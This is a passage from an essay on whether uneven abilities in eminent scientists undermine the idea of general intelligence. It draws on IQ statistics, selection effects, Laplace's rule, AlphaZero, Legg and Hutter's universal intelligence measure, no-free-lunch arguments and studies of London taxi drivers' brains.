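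A better documented case is William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began a long study of Californian children with high IQs. He rejected Shockley for scoring 129, and also rejected Luis Alvarez, another future Nobel winner in physics, according to Nature (2016). Terman's cohort produced only a few esteemed scientists. Julian Stanley, who founded the research programme that Lubinski and Benbow later led, suspected that a specific test of quantitative reasoning would have identified both men. Their rejection is good evidence that a general score can miss a particular strength, but poor evidence of weakness, because Shockley's 129 is in the top 3%.

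Einstein's school records contradict the popular version of his story. He failed the entrance examination for the Zurich Polytechnic in 1895, but he was 16, about two years younger than the usual candidate, and he did well in mathematics and physics. His school-leaving certificate from the following year shows the top mark, 6, in algebra, geometry and physics, and a 3 in French.

The story that the French mathematician Henri Poincaré did badly on an intelligence test should carry almost no weight, though it would be the most damaging if it were true. He is supposed to have taken Alfred Binet's test as a famous adult and scored so low that a child with the same score would have counted as an imbecile. E. T. Bell told the story in his popular book *Men of Mathematics* (1937), 25 years after Poincaré's death, without giving a score or a source.

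### How uneven a single ability would leave people

Suppose one general ability contributes to every mental test, as Spearman thought, and contributes enough for any two tests to correlate at 0.5, which is about what psychologists find. Step 2 implies that a person who is exceptional at one thing will then be strong at everything. We can check this by calculation if we assume that scores follow a bell curve.

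If a woman scores three standard deviations above average on a mathematics test, her score is equivalent to 145 on an IQ scale, and about one person in 740 does as well or better.

1. People with her mathematics score are on average 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 standard deviations above average on a second test.
2. Their scores on the second test spread around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87.
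3. To be below average on the second test, she must fall short of the expected score by 1.5 / 0.87 = 1.73 of these smaller standard deviations.
4. On a bell curve, about 4% of people fall at least that far short.

She is therefore likely to be good at the second task but unlikely to be exceptional. The chance that she matches her mathematics score is also about 4%, because 3 is as far above 1.5 as 0 is below it. Her expected score on the second test corresponds to an IQ of about 122, close to the figure that people find puzzling in Feynman's case.

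The result depends heavily on the correlation between the two tests. For someone three standard deviations above average on the first test, this table gives the expected score on the second and the chance of scoring below average on it.

| Correlation between the tests | Expected score on the second test | Chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4% |
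| 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | practically none |

So step 2 is nearly true when tests correlate at 0.9, but false at the correlations found between real tests. It treats general ability as the only thing that affects performance, which Spearman never believed. His factor would leave half of the variance unexplained here, and that half may come from things like years of practice at one task and none at another.

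People have many abilities, and being bad at one is enough for a story about a hopeless genius. Suppose the same woman takes ten other tests that all depend on general ability to the same degree. If her ten results were independent given her mathematics score, the chance of at least one below-average score would be 1 − 0.958¹⁰, or about 35%. But people with the same mathematics score differ in general ability, and those with less of it tend to do worse on several tests at once, so the low scores are concentrated in fewer people. Averaging over the possible levels of general ability lowers the chance to about 26%.

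About one in four such people would be below average on at least one of ten tests, and fewer than one in five would be at least one standard deviation above average on all ten. In a population of ten million, roughly 13,500 people would be at least three standard deviations above average in mathematics, and about 400 of them would be below average on any particular second test. There would therefore be many examples of brilliant people with weak abilities even if one general ability contributed to every task.

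If anything, Roe's scientists were less uneven than this. None of their scores were below average, though we would expect four or five to be if each scientist had scored three standard deviations above average on one of her tests and their other scores had varied as in the calculation. Some of her subjects probably scored more than three standard deviations above average, which would lower the expected number. But the most likely reason is that nobody gets through a doctorate and a research career on just one ability, so the people with the most uneven abilities had already dropped out.

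A much deeper weakness would be harder to explain. If two tests correlate at 0.5, only about one in 38,000 people who score three standard deviations above average on the first would score at least two below average on the second. If several great mathematicians had well-documented scores like these, that would suggest that the abilities are more separate than the usual correlations imply. Poincaré can't be counted as an example, because nobody has produced his score. Savants do have profiles like this, but a disability or injury can depress most of someone's abilities and spare one, whatever causes the correlations in everyone else.

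### What selection for eminence does to correlations

The calculation applies to people selected for a single high score. Scientists become eminent by passing many successive filters, which weaken the correlations between abilities among those who remain.

One reason is that the people selected have similar IQs. The Cambridge scientists' IQs had a standard deviation of 6.3, less than half the usual 15. If a university selected people purely on IQ until only that much variation was left, a correlation of 0.5 between IQ and some other ability would shrink to about 0.24 among those it admitted, but it would still be 0.5 in the general population.

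Selecting people on a combination of abilities can also make those abilities negatively correlated within the selected group, even when they are positively correlated in the population. Imagine a profession that needs both mathematical and verbal skill, and admits only the top 1% of people by the sum of the two. Someone with modest verbal skill can get in only with exceptional mathematical skill, and vice versa. If the two skills correlate at 0.5 in the population, they will correlate at about −0.55 within the profession. The better mathematicians there will tend to be worse writers, and a visitor might conclude that being good at one makes people worse at the other. Yet the average member would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the general public at both. Real careers also depend on luck, persistence and interests, so the effect in science must be weaker.

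Correlations within elite groups are about as weak as we would expect from this reasoning. Roe (1951), in *Psychological Tests of Research Scientists*, found a significant correlation only between her scientists' verbal and spatial scores. *The Personality of (great/creative) Scientists* quotes a review of studies of highly creative people, in which tested intelligence correlated with creative achievement at between −0.05 and 0.31. Among 40 leading architects, test scores correlated at −0.08 with experts' ratings of their creativity. Yet the psychologists who assessed the architects tended to describe the more creative ones as "intelligent", with a correlation of 0.39. Observers seem to assume that people who are brilliant at one thing are brilliant at others, which may be part of why exceptions make such good stories.

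Selection also weakens a well-known claim that more intelligence doesn't help scientists beyond a certain point. Gibson and his colleague Phyllis Light concluded in 1967 that IQ was unrelated to success in science above a threshold that varied by discipline. The psychologist R. E. Rawles quotes their conclusion with approval in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, and points out that only ten of the 131 people in the sample were social scientists, all from economics and politics. With so few people and such a narrow range of scores, the study could easily have missed a real relationship. Hsu argues against a threshold in *Annals of psychometry*. He puts the average IQ of people with science doctorates at about 130, and says that if IQ made no difference above that level, Roe's eminent scientists should have averaged about the same. Their medians were well above it. This is suggestive but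 hardly decisive, because there are doubts about Roe's conversion to IQ.

Academic fields show a similar effect. Discover's *Verbal vs. mathematical aptitude in academics* compares fields by their average scores on the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. Across fields, average verbal scores account for none of the variance in average quantitative scores, although the two correlate among individuals. Students tend to choose fields that suit their relative strengths, so comparing philosophers with engineers mainly shows how those strengths differ. Someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that verbal and mathematical ability are unrelated.

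Readers of *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) debated an analogy with sport in the comments. One said there is obviously a "sports quotient", since a person who weighs 150 pounds will beat one who weighs 500 at tennis, sprinting, football and most other games. Another objected that Olympic athletes have a wide range of body types, each suited to a particular event. The reply was that Olympians are one in millions and compete where tiny advantages decide the result, so they tell us little about whether athletic abilities go together in everyone else. I think the reply is right about sport and applies just as well to Nobel Prize winners.

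### Does the general factor weaken at high ability?

Spearman suspected that g matters less among able people even without any filtering. He called this the law of diminishing returns. In 1989 the psychologists Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found support for it in data from two standard intelligence tests. Subtests correlated at about 0.7 on average among people with IQs below 78, and at about 0.4 among those with IQs above 122.

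Process overlap theory could explain why this might happen. Among people who all have plenty of attention and working memory, more of the differences in ability would come from skills that serve only one domain, and a person strong in one of those skills need not be strong in the others.

Psychologists still dispute whether the finding is real. Dividing people into groups by their scores changes the correlations within each group, and researchers don't agree on how to correct for this. Easy tests can also produce the pattern artificially, because many able people get nearly everything right and their scores differ little even when their abilities do. Roe's mathematics problems would have been too easy for her physicists in this way. In 2013 Aja Murray, Helen Dixon and Wendy Johnson showed that lopsided score distributions could make g appear weaker when it wasn't.

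If the weakening is real, step 2 is even harder to defend. Lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.4 in the two-test calculation raises the share of exceptional people who are below average on the second test from about 4% to almost 10%. This is only a rough guide, since the 0.4 comes from within an already selected group. But if general ability mattered less at the top, uneven geniuses would be more common, and each example would be weaker evidence that no general ability exists.

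The first premise holds, but only in a modest form. Many outstanding scientists were much better at some things than at others, and a few were probably below average at something, but Roe's and Gibson's measurements give little support to the stories of geniuses who were hopeless at something. Step 2 fails because scientists would still be uneven if a single ability contributed to all reasoning. Step 3 could still be true for some other reason, but people with very different scores can reason in the same way, so the critics would need evidence of how people reason, not only of how well they do it.

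## Axes of performance and theories of reasoning

In step 3 of their argument, the critics infer from uneven abilities that there is no unified theory of intelligence. This doesn't follow, because two people who reason in exactly the same way can have opposite strengths and weaknesses if they have had different things to learn from.

### Two learners with one rule

Imagine two learners, Dora and Emil, who want to know how often a source of events produces a success. The source could be a weighted coin, or a drug that works for some patients. Both learners use the same rule:

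estimate = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

Statisticians call this Laplace's rule of succession. It gives the right estimate for someone who considers every frequency between 0 and 1 equally likely before seeing any data. In effect, the learner starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which matter less as real data accumulate.

Dora and Emil have each seen 98 draws, 88 of them successes. All of Dora's came from source X and all of Emil's from source Y.

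1. Dora's estimate for X is (88 + 1) / (98 + 2) = 0.89.
2. Her estimate for Y is (0 + 1) / (0 + 2) = 0.5.
3. Emil's estimates are the other way round, 0.5 for X and 0.89 for Y.

Suppose both sources really succeed 90% of the time, and each learner has to guess the next draw. Dora guesses "success" for X and is right 90% of the time. She has no reason to guess either way for Y, so she tosses a fair coin and is right half the time.

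| | Correct guesses for X | Correct guesses for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | 90% | 50% |
| Emil | 50% | 90% |

One line of arithmetic accounts for all four figures in this table, though someone who saw only the table might think that Dora has a gift for X and Emil has a gift for Y, and look for a separate theory of each. In a population with equal numbers of Doras and Emils, scores on the two tasks would correlate at −1, as far from a positive manifold as possible. If half the population had seen both sources and the other half had seen neither, the scores would correlate at 1. Everyone would be following the same rule in both cases. We therefore can't tell from correlations how many rules people use, much as Thomson's sampling model showed that we can't tell from them how many causes lie behind them.

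The example favors the rebuttal because Dora and Emil differ only in experience, while real people also differ in memory and attention. A theory of reasoning can allow for these differences, since someone who applied Laplace's rule but remembered only ten draws would be using the same rule with less data. But a theory that added another allowance to explain away every weakness would be impossible to refute.

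A fairer test is to let the learners swap sources. If Dora uses the rule, she should be about as good as Emil at guessing Y after 98 draws from it. If she still can't guess Y after thousands of draws, the rule doesn't describe how she learns, at least for that source. Similarly, critics who cite a physicist who was bad at languages would have to show that he learned languages and physics by different methods. Roe and Gibson recorded scores, so their results can't settle whether the methods differed.

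### AlphaZero's three specialists

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, produced the same pattern on a larger scale. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its neural network takes a position and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses these estimates to decide which lines of play to explore. AlphaZero was given only the rules of each game. It started with random moves and improved its estimates entirely by playing against itself. Within 24 hours it had reached a superhuman level in all three games, and it convincingly beat a world-champion program in each.

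However, it learned the games separately. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well. Each network's abilities are therefore extremely uneven, superhuman at one game and hopeless at others, even though the same algorithm produced every network.

The finished players share a way of reasoning during a game, as well as a training algorithm. They all estimate and then search, and they differ mainly in the numbers their networks have learned.

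AlphaZero's generality has clear limits. Chess, shogi and Go all have two players, exact rules, no hidden information and an unambiguous result, so the program could play as many practice games as needed and always learn the outcome. The researchers also acknowledge that chess and shogi arguably suit their type of network less well than Go does. One method can evidently produce very different specialists, but AlphaZero's success doesn't show whether a similar method would work for medicine or history.

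### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Some computer scientists have tried to write down a theory that covers every task a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions. A game of chess is an environment, and so is a series of coin tosses where the agent wins money for correct guesses. They turn the definition into a formula:

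Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ. The sum runs over every computable environment in which total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

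The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests depend on it too. If a test question gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

Specialists score badly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would earn a very high reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and the machine would be useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations, because that program can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. They think a person might not score very highly compared with some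 learning algorithms either, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

AIXI, an imaginary agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has the highest possible score. It extends Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method from the 1960s, to choosing actions. At each step, AIXI does four things.

1. It considers every computable environment that it might be in.
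2. It weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it predicts what has happened so far.
3. It works out how much reward each possible course of action would bring, averaged over those environments.
4. It takes the first action of the best course.

This is a full theory of reasoning, since it specifies how an agent turns any evidence and any reward into a choice. But AIXI has an uneven ability profile. It would predict the tosses of a fair coin correctly half the time, like any other predictor, but would soon make almost no mistakes with a simple repeating pattern. Legg and Hutter concede that nobody could build it. No program can calculate K for every environment, and even if one could, the rest of the calculation would be far too large.

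### How the ranking depends on the weights

Legg and Hutter's formula reduces a whole profile to one number, but it does not fully answer Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that any choice of weights is arbitrary. The weights depend on the length of programs, which depends on the language they are written in. The weights therefore depend on the choice of *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs.

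Dora and Emil show how much this can matter. Treat guessing X and guessing Y as two environments, with one guess in each, and let the chance of being right be the expected reward. Suppose that on one machine the shortest description of X takes 3 bits and that of Y takes 5. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) The weights are then 1/8 and 1/32, and the two environments contribute these amounts to the learners' totals:

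- Dora gets 0.9/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.128.
- Emil gets 0.5/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.091.

On another machine, describing Y might take 3 bits and describing X might take 5. Emil would then score 0.128 and Dora 0.091, although neither has changed.

The choice of machine does limited harm in pure prediction. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the limit on an ideal predictor's total number of mistakes therefore changes only by a constant. An agent that chooses its own actions has no such guarantee, because it may never see the evidence that would correct its starting assumptions.

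Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad choice of weights can make AIXI perform very poorly. They choose weights that make AIXI nearly certain it is in a world that behaves normally as long as it follows some arbitrary routine, but never rewards it again if it departs from that routine. While AIXI follows the routine, this world looks exactly like an ordinary one, so no observation can make it less certain. If it is 99% certain, it expects a reward of at most about 0.01 from departing, on a scale from 0 to 1. It will therefore stick to any routine that seems likely to bring noticeably more reward than that. If its task is to predict a string of ones and zeros, it could forever follow a routine that gets only a third of them right, when random guesses would get half. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which restates the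 theory, likewise notes that AIXI may never act optimally if the weights are bad enough.

 

The score is just as easy to manipulate by choosing the weights. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI scores close to the minimum under some weights, while any routine that a computer could follow, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under others. They call the measure "entirely subjective". Even a partial ranking of agents depends on the weights. Chen, the invented person with the lowest score on every task, came last under any positive weights. No agent is in Chen's position across all computable environments, because for every agent, some environment rewards what it does and punishes its rivals.

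These proofs use contrived weights, and Leike and Hutter describe the machines behind them as unnatural. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would barely change the ranking of highly intelligent agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) partly supports this. It turns the measure into a practical test by drawing random programs from one simple machine, and the agents that the researchers expected to be more intelligent scored higher. Minor changes to the machine made no qualitative difference, but the researchers tried only one basic design. Leike and Hutter report that attempts to identify a single natural machine have failed so far. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weights.

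Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint therefore still stands, despite an ambitious attempt to answer it. But AIXI reasons the same way whatever weights it starts with. It updates them on the evidence and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The theory is unified but incomplete, because someone has to supply the starting weights, just as Laplace's rule needs a starting assumption about which frequencies are likely.

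### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics think that mathematics rules out general intelligence. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. If every possible problem counts equally, no problem-solving algorithm does better on average than any other, or better than chance.

Suppose, for example, that a coin is tossed three times and the task is to predict the third result from the first two. There are eight possible sequences of heads (H) and tails (T). Someone who always predicts a repeat of the second result is right about HHH, HTT, THH and TTT, while someone who always predicts a change is right about the other four. Every other rule also gets four out of eight, because each opening pair is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another.

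François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, used the theorem in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* to conclude that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that we can understand a problem-solving algorithm only in relation to a specific problem. He argued that human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

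Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He accepts the theorem but denies that it matters in the real world. If every sequence of coin tosses were equally likely, the next toss after a thousand heads in a row would still be as likely to be tails as heads. In the real world, it would probably be heads. Suppose that in the three-toss example HHH and TTT each occur a quarter of the time, and the other six sequences share the remaining half equally. Predicting a repeat is then right two-thirds of the time, and predicting a change only one-third. Legg and Hutter make the same reply in defense of their measure, which doesn't weight all environments equally.

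Yudkowsky then ranks several ways of predicting a coin by how wide a range of realistic environments they can handle.

- A fixed rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular coin and can't learn about any other.
- Laplace's rule starts without knowledge of any particular coin. After a couple of hundred tosses it does about as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it can learn the frequency of any other coin too.
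- A person can also spot a pattern such as HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule would only ever conclude that a third of the tosses are heads.
- Solomonoff induction can learn any pattern that a reasonably short program could generate, but the calculation is intractable.

The fixed rule still does better on its own coin, but only slightly and mostly in the first few tosses, so generality reduces performance little in this case.

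Chollet also asked whether a newborn human brain could learn to control the body of an octopus, or even survive in one for more than a few days. Yudkowsky replies that the part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed rule, and so unable to adapt. Or it might be like a learner who uses Laplace's rule but begins as if she had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. She also starts at 73%, but she revises her estimate as she sees more tosses. After a thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, her estimate would be about 13%. On the first toss she and the fixed rule give the same estimate, so one set of scores is weak evidence of how someone reasons.

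Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, which doesn't apply to a world where some patterns are more common than others. But his ranking doesn't show that one efficient method could handle everything. No computer can run the most general method on his list. He also ranks people by the patterns they can spot, not by how they spot them. We may outperform Laplace's rule because we have a better general method, or because our brains contain thousands of separate tricks.

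### Intelligence as a bundle of specialised methods

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, which its writer describes as exploratory and unconfident, names these two possibilities. The *compact hypothesis* is that some method that is not a collection of narrower ones can efficiently solve real-world problems across many domains. The *ensemble hypothesis* is that the only efficient way to cover many domains is to combine many narrow methods. The essay does not count AIXI as compact, despite its short formula.

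The difference matters for recursive self-improvement. If the compact hypothesis is true, a system that gets better at prediction in one domain should get better in many others. If the ensemble hypothesis is true, it has to learn most domains separately. The essayist would then expect AI to progress much more slowly, and thinks strongly superhuman systems might never be worth what they cost to develop.

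Some of the essay's evidence for an ensemble comes from how people recognise faces. Damage to one part of the brain can leave adults unable to tell faces apart although they still recognise other objects, and very rarely the reverse happens. This is good evidence of separate machinery. The essay also reports that six-month-old babies distinguish human faces and monkey faces about equally well, but by nine months they are better with human ones. This is weaker evidence, because a single learning rule would have much the same effect on a child in Dora's position, who saw human faces every day and hardly ever saw a monkey.

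Evolutionary psychology has a more extreme version of the ensemble hypothesis, set out in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015). Tooby proposes that any program that makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. He reasons that the universe is vast and brains are tiny, so evolution favoured shortcuts that ignore nearly all the available information but work very well in one domain, such as judging facial expressions or avoiding contagion. He compares these programs to savants. In his view, a mind becomes more intelligent by adding different kinds of program, and there is no master algorithm to discover.

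Tooby adds that a bundle of programs creates problems of its own. Something has to determine which program to use for which problem, and programs that store information in different forms need a way to exchange it. Programs can also conflict, as when he climbed halfway up a cliff and his terror of falling made it harder to reach safety.

Tooby gives no measurements, and AlphaZero counts against a literal reading of his law. According to *Learning to Play*, all earlier strong chess and shogi programs relied on heuristics designed for their particular game, and AlphaZero beat them with a general learning method. The law fits AlphaZero's finished networks quite well, since each is excellent at one game and useless at others, but it doesn't fit the algorithm that trained them.

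In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that people only seem general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess program.

Goldfeder and colleagues base their argument against general AI partly on limited resources. A system with 1,000 hours of training could spend 100 hours on each of ten tasks, but only one hour on each of 1,000. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the share for each falls towards zero. They add that when a network learns several tasks at once, the tasks can compete for its capacity and make it worse at some of them, which is called *negative transfer*. Some large AI models deal with this by sending each input to a specialised part of the network. Goldfeder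 and colleagues therefore see even apparently general models as collections of specialists. They doubt that one AI system used to fold both proteins and laundry could fold proteins as well as a specialised system.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They hold that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain ever has enough of these, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

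They are right that we learn little about real minds by assuming unlimited time and memory. But the fraction of all possible problems that a mind can solve is a poor measure of generality, because most possible problems are as patternless as the sequences in the no-free-lunch theorem, and nobody needs to solve them. Goldfeder and colleagues also use that theorem against general-purpose algorithms, and Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet applies to them too. Their argument from limited resources is stronger, but it assumes that the tasks have little in common. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. How much structure useful tasks share is an empirical question.

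### A general method for building specialists

A defender of unified theories can accept nearly all of this and reply that the general method may be a way to build specialists. The essay on compactness allows for this within the ensemble hypothesis, suggesting that a general system might produce a new narrow method for each new kind of problem, or might consist of a procedure for choosing among such methods. AlphaZero worked this way for three board games, using one general learning algorithm to train a separate specialist network for each.

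Goldfeder and colleagues take a similar position. They want AI researchers to aim for a system that can learn to surpass people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure the system by how fast it learns new skills, so it could do well even if its abilities were very uneven when tested. They also accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods which benefit from more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. They expect engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, though the finished system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

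A method of this kind would also give self-improvement a single target. If engineers found a way for AlphaZero's learning algorithm to learn twice as much from each game, they could expect better players of chess, shogi and Go, whereas making a chess network stronger does not improve a Go network. The critics overlook this possibility when they conclude from the existence of many abilities that there is nothing to improve.

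It is much less certain whether such a method can extend to most useful work. A system that builds specialists has to make assumptions about the tasks it will meet, and each specialist needs something to learn from. AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed, but a system learning to treat patients could not practice on millions of them. Tooby's coordination problem would also remain, since real work often needs several specialists at once.

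The builder might also be a bundle, with one set of tricks for producing game players and another for producing scientists. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that made dramatic progress in predicting protein shapes, is a small piece of evidence for this. Goldfeder and colleagues note that its success depended on training methods and design choices specific to that task, so DeepMind did not simply apply AlphaZero's algorithm to proteins.

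Step 3's conclusion therefore doesn't follow, but it could still be true. Nobody has yet produced a theory of reasoning that is both general and practical. AIXI covers every computable task but nobody can run it, while Laplace's rule and AlphaZero work in practice but cover only a few kinds of task. Perhaps no such theory exists, but the example of a great physicist who was bad at French is poor evidence for that.

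## Brain plasticity and what uneven human abilities show about it

The physicist who was bad at French may have spent his youth on physics. In that case his marks reflect how he used his time, and he might have become good at French if he had studied it more. Or he may have been born with a brain that handled equations well and languages badly. Which explanation is right depends partly on *plasticity*, lasting change in the brain's structure or function caused by experience, practice or injury. Uneven scores are weak evidence about plasticity, because very different histories can produce the same scores.

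Ada, the invented person who scored 90 for algebra and 40 for remembering faces, could have reached those scores in at least three ways. The scores in this table are relative to other people her age.

| Explanation | Algebra at 10 | Algebra at 30 | Faces at 10 | Faces at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 40 | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Inheritance | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Choosing work that suits her | 65 | 90 | 40 | 40 |

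A researcher who tested Ada only at age 30 would record scores of 90 and 40 whatever her history, but testing her at age 10 as well would make it possible to tell the histories apart, at least roughly. Some inherited differences appear only as a child grows, so the best studies also follow similar people who don't practise.

A single comparison between string players and other people can easily mislead us about the effects of early practice. A light touch on the left little finger, which string players use to press the strings, produces an unusually strong response in their brains, and the response is stronger in those who took up the instrument earlier, with a correlation of 0.79. Early practice may have caused this, but the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer (2023) point out in *Against cortical reorganisation* that people with a finer sense of touch may be more likely to persist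 with an instrument. People who start early have also usually practised for longer in total, so the age at which they started may not matter in itself.

### A memory for digits

In the late 1970s the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase trained a student, Steve Faloon, to memorize strings of digits. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson describes him as about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find. They read him random digits, one per second, and he tried to repeat them in order. After a correct answer the next list was one digit longer, and after a mistake it was one digit shorter. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reports that more than 230 hours of practice raised his span from 7 digits to 79.

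Faloon, a keen long-distance runner, did this by turning groups of three or four digits into running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He then combined these groups into larger ones. When the researchers chose digits that made no sense as running times, his span fell almost to where it had started. When they switched to letters, he could repeat only about six.

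If practice had enlarged a general memory capacity for anything he heard, an elevenfold gain with digits should have brought a large gain with letters. Chase and Ericsson proposed instead that skilled people store such groups in long-term memory, with cues that let them retrieve the groups almost immediately. Skill can spread a little when two tasks use the same material. For example, Chase and Ericsson note that expert mental calculators generally have digit spans two or three times the normal size, as a side effect of doing arithmetic in their heads.

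Faloon was only one person, but the method doesn't seem to require an unusual brain. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes training two people with average spans to memorise strings of 80 to 90 digits. They learned to turn digits into historical dates or concrete nouns, and to imagine placing these along a familiar route.

Ericsson and Charness (1994), in *Expert Performance*, make the much broader claim that experts owe their performance mainly to acquired skills, not to innate ability. The digit experiments can't establish this, because they show what practice can do for one person, not why some people get further than others who practise just as much. When Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies in 2014, the amount of deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the differences in performance at games, 21% in music and 4%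 in education.

Chess masters' memory advantage is similarly narrow. In 1973 Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The master put about 16 pieces back in the right places, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed randomly, all three players got only three or four right. A later review by Fernand Gobet and Simon found that stronger players keep a small advantage with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns occur by chance.

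This comparison rules out the simple explanation that masters remember everything they see exceptionally well, though it can't show whether they were born with a talent for learning chess patterns. A single set of scores can therefore eliminate some explanations, especially when the tests differ in only one respect.

### What London taxi drivers gained and lost

To get a licence, a London taxi driver has to learn about 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest. This usually takes three or four years, and about half of those who try don't qualify. In 2000, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues compared the brains of qualified drivers with those of other people, focusing on the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain* reports that the back of the hippocampus was larger in the drivers and the front was smaller, and that both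 differences were greater in those who had driven for longer.

Woollett and Maguire (2009), in *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, gave 20 drivers and 20 other men a much wider set of tests. The groups did equally well on attention, working memory and reasoning. On the 22 memory measures, the drivers were better at recognising London landmarks and judging the distances between them. They also did better at recalling facts about their own lives, although the published statistics for that test don't agree with each other. They did worse on five measures:

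- redrawing a complicated figure from memory after a delay
- remembering which words went together, both immediately and later
- learning where 16 objects belonged on a board
- remembering the objects' places half an hour later

With 22 measures and the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about one false positive. Eight differences are hard to attribute to luck, even though several came from the same tests. Still, the study compared different people at one time, so perhaps men with this kind of memory are more likely to become taxi drivers. The drivers' memory scores were also unrelated to how long they had been driving, which weakens the idea that driving harmed their memory, unless the harm occurred during training.

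In *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) then studied trainees before and after training. They tested and scanned 79 trainees at the start, along with 31 men who weren't training. Three or four years later, 39 trainees who had qualified returned, as did 20 who had failed or given up.

| | Qualified | Did not qualify | Not training |
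|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested twice | 39 | 20 | 31 |
| Months in training | 38.8 | 35.8 | – |
| Hours of training per week | 34.6 | 16.7 | – |
| Significant growth at the back of the hippocampus | Yes | No | No |

At the start, the groups did not differ significantly in IQ, memory or brain structure. By the end, the back of the hippocampus had grown in every trainee who qualified. The new drivers judged distances between landmarks better than the men who hadn't trained, but were worse at redrawing a complicated figure after half an hour. The unsuccessful trainees had also become better with landmarks. On average, they had trained for roughly 2,600 hours, compared with 5,800 for those who qualified.

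This is much better evidence that learning changed the drivers' brains, but it is not conclusive, because nobody randomly assigned the men to study for 35 hours a week or for 17. Woollett and Maguire suggest that those who qualified may have inherited brains that change more readily, which the first scans might not have revealed. Only 20 of the 40 trainees who failed or dropped out returned for the second scans, and they might have differed from those who did not return.

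The drivers' poorer figure drawing suggests that learning London's streets weakened another ability. Lost practice can't easily explain this, since hardly anyone practises redrawing complicated figures. Perhaps the drivers' knowledge of London used up some capacity for storing new visual associations. Woollett and Maguire mention a hint from earlier work that the pattern may reverse after drivers retire, which would fit this explanation. The weakness also has limits. In another study, Woollett and Maguire found that drivers learned the layout of an unfamiliar town better than other people did, although they had more trouble fitting a new district into the London they already knew.

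Costs of this kind may seem to conflict with the positive correlations between abilities, but they don't. Suppose everyone has a stock of some mental resource and divides it between two abilities. For any one person, more of one then means less of the other. Across people, the correlation between the two abilities is roughly

(T − S) / (T + S)

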